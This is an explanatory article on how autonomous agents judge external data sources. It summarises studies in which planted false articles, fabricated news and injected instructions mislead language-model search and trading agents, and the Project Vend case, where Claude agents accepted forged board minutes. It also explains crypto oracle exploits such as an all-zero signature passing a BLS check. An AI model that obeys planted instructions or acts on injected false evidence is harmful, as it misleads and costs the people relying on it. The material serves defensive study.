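# How autonomous agents should decide which external data sources to trust

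## Why an agent cannot check outside data for itself

An autonomous agent is a program that takes actions with consequences, such as paying an invoice, selling shares or filing a form, without a person approving each one. Most of those actions depend on facts about the outside world, like a price, an entry in a company register or a piece of news. The agent receives reports of these facts rather than observing them itself. Here, a report is one statement by one source about one fact, and a source is the person, organisation, sensor or market that the statement comes from. The agent has to decide which sources to rely on, and how far.

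The problem is clearest in blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in step by running the same programs on the same inputs. These programs, called smart contracts, hold money and release it when a coded condition is met. A contract that insures a farmer against drought needs the rainfall figure but cannot look it up. *SoK: Oracles from the Ground Truth to Market Manipulation* (2021), a survey of 17 systems, explains that if every computer on the network fetched the figure from a website, they might get different answers and fail to agree on the ledger. A contract can therefore read only what is already on the ledger, and an outside service called an oracle has to put the rainfall figure there. The term "oracle" covers any service that supplies outside data to a program that cannot observe the world itself.

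The oracle problem remains even when delivery works perfectly. The contract can verify that the rainfall figure came from the agreed oracle and that nobody changed it, but not whether it actually rained. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, gives the example of Oraclize, an early service that attached a cryptographic proof to each delivery. The proof showed that the data had arrived intact but did not establish whether it was true.

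Agents that don't use blockchains have the same problem. They include trading programs that buy and sell based on headlines, and language-model agents, which use a model like those behind chatbots to search, read documents and operate other software. The three cases below involve a price, a record and a news item.

In 2019 Synthetix, a blockchain trading platform, was buying currency prices from several commercial services when one of them began to report the Korean won at 1,000 times its value. Its oracle had a mechanism for throwing out odd values, Synthetix explained afterwards, but an earlier outage that its error reporting had missed left only two services supplying the won. With two figures there is no telling which is the odd one, so the oracle took an average. (The average of a correct price and one 1,000 times too high is about 500 times too high.)

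The record comes from an office vending business. The AI company Anthropic had a version of its Claude model run the business, and handed it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for adversarial testing, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts. Joanna Stern's article for the Journal, which To Vima also carries, describes what the reporter Katherine Long did with it. Long showed the agent a PDF "proving" that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation with a mission of fun for the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had halted all for-profit sales and suspended the powers of a second agent that acted as chief executive. The two agents talked it over and accepted the coup, and everything in the machine became free. Anthropic had added no special defences, so this is a floor rather than a fair measure of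 what agents can manage. Still, Delaware keeps a public register of corporations, and nothing in Stern's account suggests that either agent consulted it. (Had they done so, they would have been relying on another report, though a much better one.)

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the US energy secretary Chris Wright posted that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the Strait of Hormuz, but no escort had taken place. US crude fell as much as 19%, Fortune (2026) reported, and a fund that tracks oil futures lost $84 million of its market value in ten minutes. The post didn't cause the whole fall, since oil was already declining, according to Bloomberg's *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026). A careful program checking the post in those minutes would have found that the account was real and belonged to the right official, and that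 the message was recent and unambiguous.

### Three traditions

Blockchain oracle design arose because smart contracts pay out automatically, and their builders did not want one trusted party to be able to trigger the payment. Caldarelli's history of the field describes a series of attempts to avoid relying on a single party. An early Bitcoin project, Orisi, used several reporters, but anonymous reporters can collude, and one person can pose as many. Truthcoin, conceived in 2014, tried to make liars lose money, and it was still in development in 2025. These designs assume that liars are anonymous and want money, which makes deposits and penalties the natural remedy, but these don't protect against someone who gains more from a lie than the system can take away.

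Source-reliability estimation, a topic in statistics and computer science, deals with conflicting answers when the correct one is unknown, such as several doctors' notes on the same patient or websites that list different birth dates for the same author. The methods use the pattern of disagreement to estimate the true answers and each source's accuracy together. The basic models assume that every source has a fixed error rate and errs independently of the others, so they treat a liar as a source that is often wrong. They would therefore give a high rating to a source that tells the truth 99 times in order to be believed when it lies the hundredth time.

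An intelligence analyst has few reports to work with, often only one, from an informant with his own motives. The adversary being reported on is patient, wants the analyst to be wrong, and may have recruited the informant. The analyst may never learn whether a report was true. NATO's Admiralty Code, the best-known tool in intelligence analysis for this problem, therefore has the analyst grade the source with a letter and the report with a number, so that analysts don't accept an implausible report just because it came from a good informant. These grades depend on human judgment, which is too slow for a trading program that may take in thousands of reports an hour.

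### Five ways a report can be bad

1. Honest error. The source tries to report the truth and gets it wrong, as the service that supplied the won price did. Wright's post belongs here too if his own explanation holds: he called it "a miscommunication in our department", according to Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes 'Full Ownership' for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026). People who build oracles also make mistakes. *SoK* ranks human errors by how likely they are, and puts configuring the oracle itself in the likeliest class, well above reading off an exchange rate.

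2. Out of date. The report was true when the source made it. Every oracle adds some delay, and the more elaborate the polling, the longer the delay. Some designs accept staleness on purpose. A time-weighted average price, which is the mean over a window of time, blunts a momentary spike, but as Caldarelli notes it also hides genuine ones. If a price falls 30% and stays down, a 30-minute average shows a fall of only 1% after the first minute.

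3. Misread. The source is right, and someone between the source and the action takes it to mean something else. On 7 April 2025 a headline that the White House might pause most tariffs for 90 days sent US stocks through an 8% swing in about half an hour. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces it to what was apparently one person's wrong interpretation of a remark by Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser. There is a duller variety as well: two services publish a "volatility" figure for the same asset, measured over slightly different periods, and the numbers disagree although both are correct.

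4. Altered on the way. The source made a true report and a different one arrived. An attacker can change the data while it sits in a database, or in transit. The tampering can also happen at the sensor: Stuxnet, a piece of malware, manipulated the sensors on Iran's nuclear centrifuges so that the machines failed quietly.

5. False on purpose. Long's board minutes are one example. Another dates from April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. Share prices dropped and recovered within minutes. Fortune (2013) thought it likely that many high-speed trading firms' computers had "read" the tweet, but doubted that computers had started the fall.

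All five cases look the same to the agent, which receives a well-formed statement each time, but they need different remedies. A digital signature exposes tampering in transit but does nothing about an honest error. Averaging many sources reduces the effect of an honest error, though it may not help against a lie that all of them have repeated. The categories can also overlap. The tariff headline began as a misreading, and every newsroom that passed it on in good faith then made an honest error.

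### What one report is worth

Suppose the agent knows how reliable a source is. How far should a single report move it? Bayes' rule answers this, and it is easiest to use with odds. An event with a 1% probability has odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a report if the event happened, divided by its probability if the event did not. If a source reports "yes" 90% of the time when the event happened and 10% of the time when it did not, the ratio for a "yes" is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. If the odds start at 1 to 99, one "yes" raises them to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12, about 8%.

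Suppose a source is right nine times out of ten about an event that happens on 100 of 10,000 occasions. The source correctly reports "yes" on 90 of those 100 occasions, and wrongly reports "yes" on 990 of the other 9,900. So 990 of its 1,080 "yes" reports, or eleven out of twelve, are false.

An agent could look for a better source, but a source can be better in different ways. The table keeps the 1% starting point and changes the source.

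| Reports "yes" when it happened | Reports "yes" when it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 90% |

For rare events, whether a report can be trusted depends mainly on how seldom the source raises false alarms. Catching nearly every real event adds almost nothing to the report's reliability. This is a problem for anyone who trades on news, because the reports that move markets most are about events nobody expected.

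The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are right. A second "yes" multiplies the odds by 9 again only if the second source did not copy the first. The 10% in the example is a past rate, from a time when perhaps nobody had much reason to lie. Liars can choose when to lie, so when a false "yes" would earn someone millions, the chance of one may be far above 10%, and records from times when little was at stake would not reveal it.

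### How an agent differs from a contract

A smart contract never does this calculation. Its programmer chose the oracle in advance, and the contract reads a number and executes. According to the newsletter provinggroundxyz, the difference is timing: a contract uses data at the moment of execution, while an agent uses it earlier, when deciding whether to act and on what terms. An agent also chooses its sources and reads free text, so it can look for a second source, wait an hour, pay a smaller amount, ask a person, or do nothing. A contract has these options only if someone coded them in.

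The same freedom exposes the agent to more kinds of attack. A false price can only be too high or too low, but a false document can come with forged support, as Long's did. Text can also contain instructions that the model obeys, an attack known as prompt injection. In information injection, the attacker instead plants false content that the agent takes as evidence. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), a study of such attacks, finds no flaw in the agent's reasoning in these cases. The agent reaches a false conclusion because its evidence is false. In one example, an agent checks whether a firm monitors its systems as regulations require, and a single poisoned data stream is enough to make nonexistent monitoring appear real.

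The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2025) argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that an agent can't avoid sources that an adversary may have manipulated without giving up what makes it useful, which is its ability to draw on the whole web. Their title refers to a fighter pilot's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The pilot's radar could be jammed or fooled, but only within the limits of physics, whereas "text can claim anything". They add that a faster cycle leaves less time for verification, and that an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure.

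Caldarelli argues that even a very capable model would not solve the problem by judging a report's truth from its content, though Caldarelli accepts that models help. In one test the paper cites, researchers at the oracle company Chainlink had GPT-4 settle 1,660 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The system got up to 89% right and did best where clear official data existed, as with sports results. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would very likely score higher. But a better model still works from reports, and if the original documents are wrong, its answer will be wrong too. Caldarelli therefore sees the model as one more component that users have to trust, in addition to the old ones. Taking a vote among several models helps less than it seems to, because they probably learned from much the same data and may all invent the same answer where that data doesn't provide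 one.

Caldarelli's objection that AI cannot verify truth "in a cryptographically meaningful way" seems right, but it sets a severe standard that courts and banks don't meet either. An agent only needs a high enough probability that the data is true for the action it is about to take, and better models and better sources both help with that. Schneier and Raghavan's essay invites a similar reply. They write that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations, and a reader commented under the essay that shops and hospitals run on fallible people and work pretty well. The reader's point holds as long as the people in the hospital don't all make the same mistake at once and nobody is paying them to make it.

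## Which sources language-model agents trust when given no rules

Language models favour some sources over others even without being told to. A procedure for choosing sources has to improve on this default behaviour. Researchers measured much of it in 2026, mostly by giving a model claims that can't all be true and recording which one it accepts.

### Governments first, strangers last

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports the most tightly controlled of these tests. It covered 13 models that anyone can download, from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and dating from 2024 and early 2025. Each model read two tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one of the two values. There were 7,440 such pairs. In some runs the tables had no source, and in others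 each was attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. Because everything was made up, the models could not use facts from their training.

A model may lean towards one answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the source, for instance because that table came first. The researchers therefore measured how far the sources changed the model's answer:

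preference for source x over source y = P(A, when A comes from x and B from y) − P(A, when neither has a source)

P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to answer A. Suppose it is 55% without sources, and 80% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. The preference for the registry on this pair is then 25 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the preference over all the pairs.

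Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to private persons and social media users. The combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. Every model preferred a table with a source to one without, even if the source was a random username. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations to smaller ones, and users with more followers to users with fewer.

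This is a sensible enough default, since a civil registry is usually more reliable about birth dates than a stranger online. But ranking sources by type doesn't show when a normally good source is wrong. An agent using such a ranking would probably have favoured the US energy secretary's incorrect post about the tanker escort.

Most of the models put too little probability on abstaining, which is more worrying. When two values are equally plausible and no sources are given, the right response is that nobody can tell. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less, and seven of those gave it under 3%. The other four, which were among the larger models, gave it 30% to 59%.

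Asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to find out. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their actual choices in 195 cases, and the two were opposite in 38.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,855 news events, using the names of real outlets. For each event, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The choices shifted noticeably when the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the skew in their choices and sometimes made it worse.

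Some of these preferences make sense. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on a health paper and 19% when it was on a computer vision paper. Others depend on how the source's name is written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking desk in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle. Models might therefore prefer an impostor with a convincing name to the real organisation under an unfamiliar one.

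Some instructions do work. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano choose among Amazon sellers and told it to put price first, it picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. The model followed an instruction about what to look for much better than the other models followed an instruction about what to disregard. The two tasks differ in other ways, but this result suggests that a procedure should give an agent positive criteria ("prefer the company register for questions of ownership") and not just warn it against bias.

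### Saying it twice

The ranking of sources is fragile. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users, the weakest kind of source, and varied how the users' answer appeared. The table shows how much each version shifted the models' original preference.

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users, the same table printed twice | 34 points |
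| One user, the same table printed twice | 30 points |
| Two users, the table printed once under both names | 6 points |

The effect follows the number of copies rather than the number of separate sources. If the models were counting sources, the first and last rows would match, and the middle row would be close to zero, because a second copy from the same user adds no evidence. Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched from the government's answer to the one from social media. Schuster and colleagues call this repetition bias. It matters for any agent that searches the web, because a dozen sites can carry the same press release.

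An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with a repeated table as the unchanged model gave without the repetition. They trained it on newspapers and private persons, then tested it on governments and social media users. The training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when a government faced a social media user. When a government faced a table with no source, the effect fell by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

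This is a good result for one small model on one artificial task. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would also have worked in that task. Duplicates are harder to recognise on the web, and it isn't known whether the training carries over.

### One false search result

The models in those tests answered in a single step from text they were given. An agent can search, so when two sources disagree it can look for a third. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents do this. They used GPT-5 to generate four miniature webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites about invented laws, companies and studies. They wrote questions about the articles, discarded those that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, and kept 587. An agent had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading for each question. In half the runs, the researchers put one false article, written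 on the question's topic, at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles in place.

| Model | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition. All six models are OpenAI's, and the newest dates from August 2025.

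The agents hardly searched more when the results included a false article. GPT-5 made 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article, although it had been told that articles might contain fabrications and that it should compare several. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell sharply. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, but GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence.

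Reading more articles did not always help. On the same question, GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. The false article described the true figure as a widespread misreporting, which may have given GPT-5 a reason to dismiss the other articles, though Shah and Ozgur did not test this.

People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. This baseline covers only 50 questions from one of the four webs, and Shah and Ozgur use it only to show that the answers could be found. Participants also seem to have seen each question in both conditions, so some would have found the right answer before seeing the false article, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 93% and 18%.

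It is less clear how much of the damage came from the article's position. Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat rank as a sign of reliability, but they always placed the false article first. A well-written false article on exactly the right topic might have been nearly as effective in fifth place.

*DRNOISE* (2026) found similar behaviour in a newer model, GPT-5.4. It tested the model on questions whose answers have to be pieced together from several records, and added a false summary that gave an answer directly. In all 100 runs the agent found both the summary and at least some of the true evidence, yet its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. A direct answer seems to make the agent stop searching early, even when it has already found some of the evidence against that answer.

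*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studied agents that write long reports from many searches. A single misleading document raised the share of reports with the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average. The study used only documents that several models consistently classed as misleading when asked to check them. So at least some models could spot the problem when asked, but agents often did not do so when writing a report.

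### When the agent trades

A reader can catch a wrong answer in a report later, but a trade can't wait for that check. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured the effect of information injection, the planting of false evidence, on agents that trade shares. Their hypothetical attacker can only post text where the agent's news feed will pick it up.

Wang and Saxena chose GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, for their main agent because traders who act on news need fast, inexpensive decisions. For each of 15 US stocks, the agent received prices, technical indicators and news, and replied with buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. The researchers recorded its decision on ordinary news, added a fabricated item, and counted how often the action or the quantity changed. Fabricated news changed 62% of decisions. Planted instructions, such as those telling a model to ignore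 its orders, changed 14%, or 16% excluding one type that targeted tools this agent didn't have. The decision never changed in 150 repeat runs with nothing added, so chance does not explain the result.

The gap makes sense because the agent is instructed to trade on news, and a false headline looks like any other news, while a command to abandon the trading policy conflicts with the rest of the prompt. A model that scores well on prompt-injection tests may therefore still be easy to mislead with false news.

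The agent did check which company a story was about, and a fabrication naming a different company changed only 7% of decisions. But mixing the false item with as many as 240 ordinary headlines gave no protection. Those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the claim, so the test shows only that adding more headlines doesn't reduce a false one's influence. A denial from the company might have reduced it.

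### Looking credible

Wang and Saxena also found that removing either the named source or the urgent wording from one false claim cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. This is the study's most striking result, but it comes from one of its smallest tests, which used only that claim, one stock and five runs of each version. Presenting the claim as unconfirmed cut its success by 60% to 80%.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) provides firmer evidence. It tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. When asked for a statistical review of a claim backed by impossible statistics, all six reliably found fault with it. But when the same claim appeared among three other sources and the models were asked which one they would rely on most, they chose the source with the impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time. When that source gave minimal support for its claim instead,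 they chose it 7% to 36% of the time.

Simply telling a model that a source is reliable can also make the model trust it more. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and told the models that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the stated accuracy was 20%, and in 58.6% when it was 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 7% and 10% throughout. A source that is right 90% of the time deserves a lot of weight, but Gemma had no evidence for that figure except the sentence asserting it.

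In *The Corroboration Illusion*, however, Lu (2026) found that the name of the publisher made no difference. Lu planted articles in a news archive that three small models used to forecast events, and one article per question moved 56% of the forecasts across the 50% line. This may be because, as Wang and Saxena suggest, a trading agent pays attention to attribution and a forecaster does not. It may also be because Lu changed the publisher named in an article, whereas Wang and Saxena removed the source altogether. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, any source was better than none.

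*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) is harder to reconcile with these findings. It measured how far models, including GPT-5, revised their answers after hearing a claim, and found that they revised barely more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Popularity had a slightly larger but still tiny effect. Perhaps models rely on the source when nothing else separates two claims, as with the invented tables, but give it little weight once they have an opinion of their own. If so, the ranking with governments at the top may describe a situation that agents seldom meet.

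### Bigger models and more agents

Using a more capable model helps only partly, and not against every kind of fabrication. In Wang and Saxena's tests, five of the strongest fabrications changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. GPT-4o rejected fake indicator readings, which contradicted the real readings it was given, but nearly always acted on invented company news when it had no information to contradict it. GPT-5 resisted the invented news better but fell for the fake readings 60% of the time.

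In the first test, false items changed none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions. Each item carried a marker identifying it as adversarial, as in most of the study. When the same items appeared in the feed as ordinary headlines, they changed 46% of Claude's decisions and between 60% and 72% of those made by three other models from OpenAI and Google, so the first test alone would have falsely reassured an operator. These rates are higher than typical fabrications would reach, because the researchers used the 12 items that had worked best on the main agent.

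Whether adding agents helps depends on how they are connected. In a separate test with eight stocks, a single agent changed its decision 75% of the time. Three analysts who debated for two rounds before a trader acted did no better, at 74%. A chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader lowered the rate to 28%. The best arrangement lowered it to 9%, using three analysts who worked separately, an aggregator that compared their assessments, and then a trader.

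The false story remained in the analysts' output in every arrangement. After a debate, the trader saw three analysts who seemed to agree on it, while in the best pipeline it saw a hedged summary and mostly did nothing. It is hard to tell whether that was good judgment or too much caution. On ordinary news, only one stock in eight led to a trade, so there is little evidence of whether the pipeline also holds back when it should act.

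Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*. They fed persistently negative posts to trading systems built on GPT-4o-mini. The posts lowered a single agent's return by 5 to 6 percentage points, but lowered the return of a system with several analysts and two coordinators by less than 2.5 points. The test covered Apple shares in one month of 2021.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) also measured the damage in money, by replaying a month of prices for about 100 US stocks to an agent that chose its own tools and steps. The agent made 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake news, so it did worse with fake news than with none. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, made 5.83% with fake news and had much smaller swings. Yan and colleagues credit its structure, but they don't report how it did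 with genuine news, so we don't know how much the fake news reduced its return, if at all.

Other attacks have succeeded less often. A survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describes AutoRedTrader, a system that generates fake financial news and refines it according to the agent's reactions. Of its fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade, compared with 62% for Wang and Saxena, whose attacker had no feedback. Wang and Saxena counted any change of action or quantity as a success. The two tests also used different agents and markets (AutoRedTrader's was Bitcoin), so neither figure is a general rate at which trading agents act on fake news.

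### What invented sources and simulated markets can't settle

The tests with invented sources can show which source a model prefers, but not whether the preference is justified, because an invented newspaper has no record of being right or wrong. The tests also made models choose without room to reason, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that other formats could give different results.

The search tests don't measure how often agents encounter planted lies. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts examine Google results for 458 questions, many chosen because sources were likely to disagree. The experts found that misinformation caused the conflict in only five. If that rate held everywhere, an agent that trusted the first result would usually be fine, and one trained to distrust it might do worse. But nobody stood to make much money from wrong answers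 to questions such as when a television series came out, and lies are likely to be more common where an agent's belief affects a payment.

In a replayed market, prices don't respond to the agent's trades, and the company in the story never issues a denial. The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 was debunked within minutes, so an agent that waited briefly would have avoided trading on it. Real brokers may also impose position limits and halts that the simulations lack. But the simulations could also understate the harm, because thousands of agents reading the same feed could all sell at once, and a test with one agent cannot measure the effect on the price.

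The results also call for caution because most come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and even GPT-5.4 is no longer new. A claim of 90% reliability hardly affected GPT-5.4, but the model stopped searching early when a false summary appeared and preferred the source with impossible statistics.

An agent can also do well on most of these tests by not reacting. An agent that ignored all breaking news would resist every fabrication but also miss every real event. Wang and Saxena therefore propose comparing defences by how many attacks still succeed when all have the same rate of false alarms on genuine news.

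## Checking that data is authentic, current and correctly understood

Language models are poor judges of whether a source is what it seems, but ordinary software can do part of the job. Before an agent considers whether a report is true, it can check who sent it, how old it is and exactly what it refers to. The hardest of these to check is authenticity, or whether the report came from its supposed source and arrived unchanged.

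### A signed price, step by step

The usual tool for checking that data is authentic is a digital signature. The publisher keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and gives out a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. Changing even one digit of the data makes the signature invalid.

Ostium, a platform for bets with borrowed money on currencies, shares and bitcoin, uses signed prices in a typical way. The auditing firm QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) describes the contracts involved. The full path looks like this:

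1. A server writes a report, which gives the asset, the price and the time.
2. The server computes a hash of the report, a short fingerprint that changes if the report does, and signs it with the private key.
3. Someone delivers the signed report to the blockchain. It doesn't matter who, because the signature travels with the report.
4. A verifying contract recomputes the hash and works out from the signature which key signed it.
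5. The contract looks for that key on a list of authorised signers.
6. If the key is on the list, the trading contract uses the price.

On 15 July 2026 an attacker got into the system behind step 2. According to Ostium's account, reported in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), the attacker first tested the method with a position of 100 USDC (a token worth a dollar) and made a profit of about 898 USDC. The attacker then repeated it on a larger scale and took $23.75 million, most of it within about five minutes. The security firm Halborn reports that the attacker opened a position at a fake bitcoin price of $5,000 and closed it at the real price of about $60,000.

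How the attacker got in is still unclear. Halborn blames a stolen private key, while Ostium has reported only unauthorised access to its off-chain systems. The signature was genuine either way, so the contract could not have distinguished between the two cases.

QuillAudits suggests requiring several independent signers and rejecting prices too far from a reference. Having several signers matters beyond price feeds. According to Runtime Verification, KelpDAO lost $292 million in April 2026 from a contract that relied on a single off-chain signer to confirm messages from another blockchain. A limit on prices would easily have caught bitcoin at $5,000, but it would also reject correct prices during a real crash, so an agent that sees a price outside the limit should probably pause rather than keep using the old price.

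### When the verifier is wrong

Four days before the Ostium attack, Bonzo Lend, a lending platform on the Hedera blockchain, lost about $9 million because of a flaw at step 4. Without a stolen key, the attacker sent a price whose signature was all zeros, and the verifying contract of Bonzo's oracle, Supra, accepted it.

BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) explains why. Supra uses a type of signature called BLS, in which a committee signs with one joint key. The contract checks an equation:

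e(S, G) = e(H, K)

S is the signature, G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, H is the report's hash turned into a point, and K is the committee's public key. The function e, called a pairing, takes two points and gives a number. If the committee's secret is k, then K = k × G and a genuine signature is S = k × H. The two sides of e(S, G) = e(H, K) then match because a pairing gives the same result whether k multiplies the first point or the second.

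The attacker submitted zero for S and named a committee whose stored key was also zero. A pairing with a zero point always gives 1, so the equation became 1 = 1 whatever the report contained. The contract should have rejected zero points before doing the calculation. Sanso (2025), in *CVE-2025-30147*, traces a related fault, found in 2025 in the Ethereum node software Besu, to the checks on the points used in such calculations.

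The rest of the system then worked as designed. The attacker had deposited 250 SAUCE tokens, worth a few dollars in total. The false report overstated the token's price by about 12 orders of magnitude, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), and Bonzo lent against the deposit within seconds. Bonzo's contracts read the latest stored price and relied on Supra to have verified it, without checking signatures themselves. In its review of the case, QuillAudits recommends using a second oracle for every asset that the platform accepts as collateral, and comparing the two prices before using either.

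Hydration, another lending and trading platform, lost about $2.23 million on 3 December 2026. Molly White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that the attacker forged a price update from the Wormhole oracle and borrowed against the inflated collateral. Antipov (2026), in *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги*, traces the cause to Frontier, a third-party component that lets blockchains of Hydration's type run Ethereum programs. The two accounts probably describe the same attack, with Antipov tracing it to a deeper layer of software. A verifying contract can be correct and still give the wrong answer if the software it runs on is faulty.

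The false price at Hydration was $2 billion for one unit of SPY, a fund that tracks US shares. All three platforms accepted prices that a person would have immediately dismissed, so even a very loose plausibility limit would have prevented most of the damage. Such a limit would do less against a forger who overstates a price by 5% every day.

### Proving what a website sent

Most of what an agent reads is unsigned. A bank's website, for example, doesn't sign the balance it displays. The secure connection assures the visitor that the page came from the bank, but the visitor can't use it to prove that to anyone else. The server proves its identity when the connection opens, and after that the server and the visitor protect their messages with shared secret keys. A visitor could therefore write a false page, protect it with the same keys and claim that the bank had sent it.

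TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, and DECO, which Zhang, Maram and colleagues published in 2020, get around this by never letting the visitor hold all the keys while the data arrives. Suppose a borrower wants to prove to a lending agent that she has $10,000 in the bank. In DECO the procedure is roughly this, and TLSNotary follows the same idea:

1. The borrower and the agent open the connection to the bank jointly, each with a share of the secret keys. The bank sees an ordinary visitor and needs no new software.
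2. The bank replies. The borrower sends the agent a commitment to the reply, which fixes its content without revealing it.
3. Only then does the agent release its share of the keys. The borrower could now forge a page, but she has already committed to the real one.
4. The borrower reveals the relevant line, or supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement such as "the balance is above $10,000" is true and reveals nothing else.

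This proves that the bank's server sent that text in that session. It doesn't prove that the bank's figure is right, and the borrower could have borrowed the $10,000 from a friend that morning. The proof is worth very little on a site where users write the content, because anyone can post a claim and then prove that the site sent it. If a third party, the notary, took part in place of the agent, the agent also has to trust that the notary and the borrower didn't collude.

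### The BN254 warning

A smart contract can't join a live web session, so it usually receives a compact zero-knowledge proof of the result. Many of these proofs use the elliptic curve BN254, for which Ethereum has a built-in pairing check. The reference site EVM Threat Models calls that check arguably the most security-critical operation of its kind on Ethereum.

On 6 December 2026, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, two researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, wrote that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", even against attackers without quantum computers. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that they named several privacy services, blockchain bridges and other applications. White notes that they did not disclose the weakness or what an attack would cost. Drake said there was a "material chance" that somebody could use one forged proof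 to empty Tornado Cash, a privacy service holding more than $440 million.

An attacker who can exploit the BN254 curve could forge a proof that a bank reported a balance it never reported, and the proof would pass every check. Until the details are public, an agent should treat a claim that rests only on a BN254 proof as if it were unsigned, at least when the sum at stake is large enough to attract a well-funded attacker.

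The warning doesn't cover every signature. The foundation said that ordinary wallets are safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*), and Ostium's price signatures appear to be the same type as wallet signatures. Supra uses a different type, which may well use BN254 because its contract relies on a pairing check.

Cryptographers already knew that the curve was weaker than intended. Zellic's *BN254 security level* puts its security at about 102 bits, down from 128. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so losing 26 bits makes an attack about 67 million times easier. But 2¹⁰² steps are still far more than anyone can compute, which suggests that the December warning is based on something new.

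Replacing the curve will be slow. Nobody can change contracts such as Tornado Cash's, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has extended the warning to BLS12-381, a common replacement, according to Maldonado's *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* (2026).

### Trusted hardware and signed media

Trusted hardware can authenticate web data without a joint procedure with the website's visitor. Some processors have a sealed area, called an enclave, designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or altering its contents. A small program inside the enclave fetches the web page, and the chip signs an attestation, a statement of which program ran and what it produced. Town Crier, a research system from 2016, used Intel chips to supply smart contracts with web data in this way.

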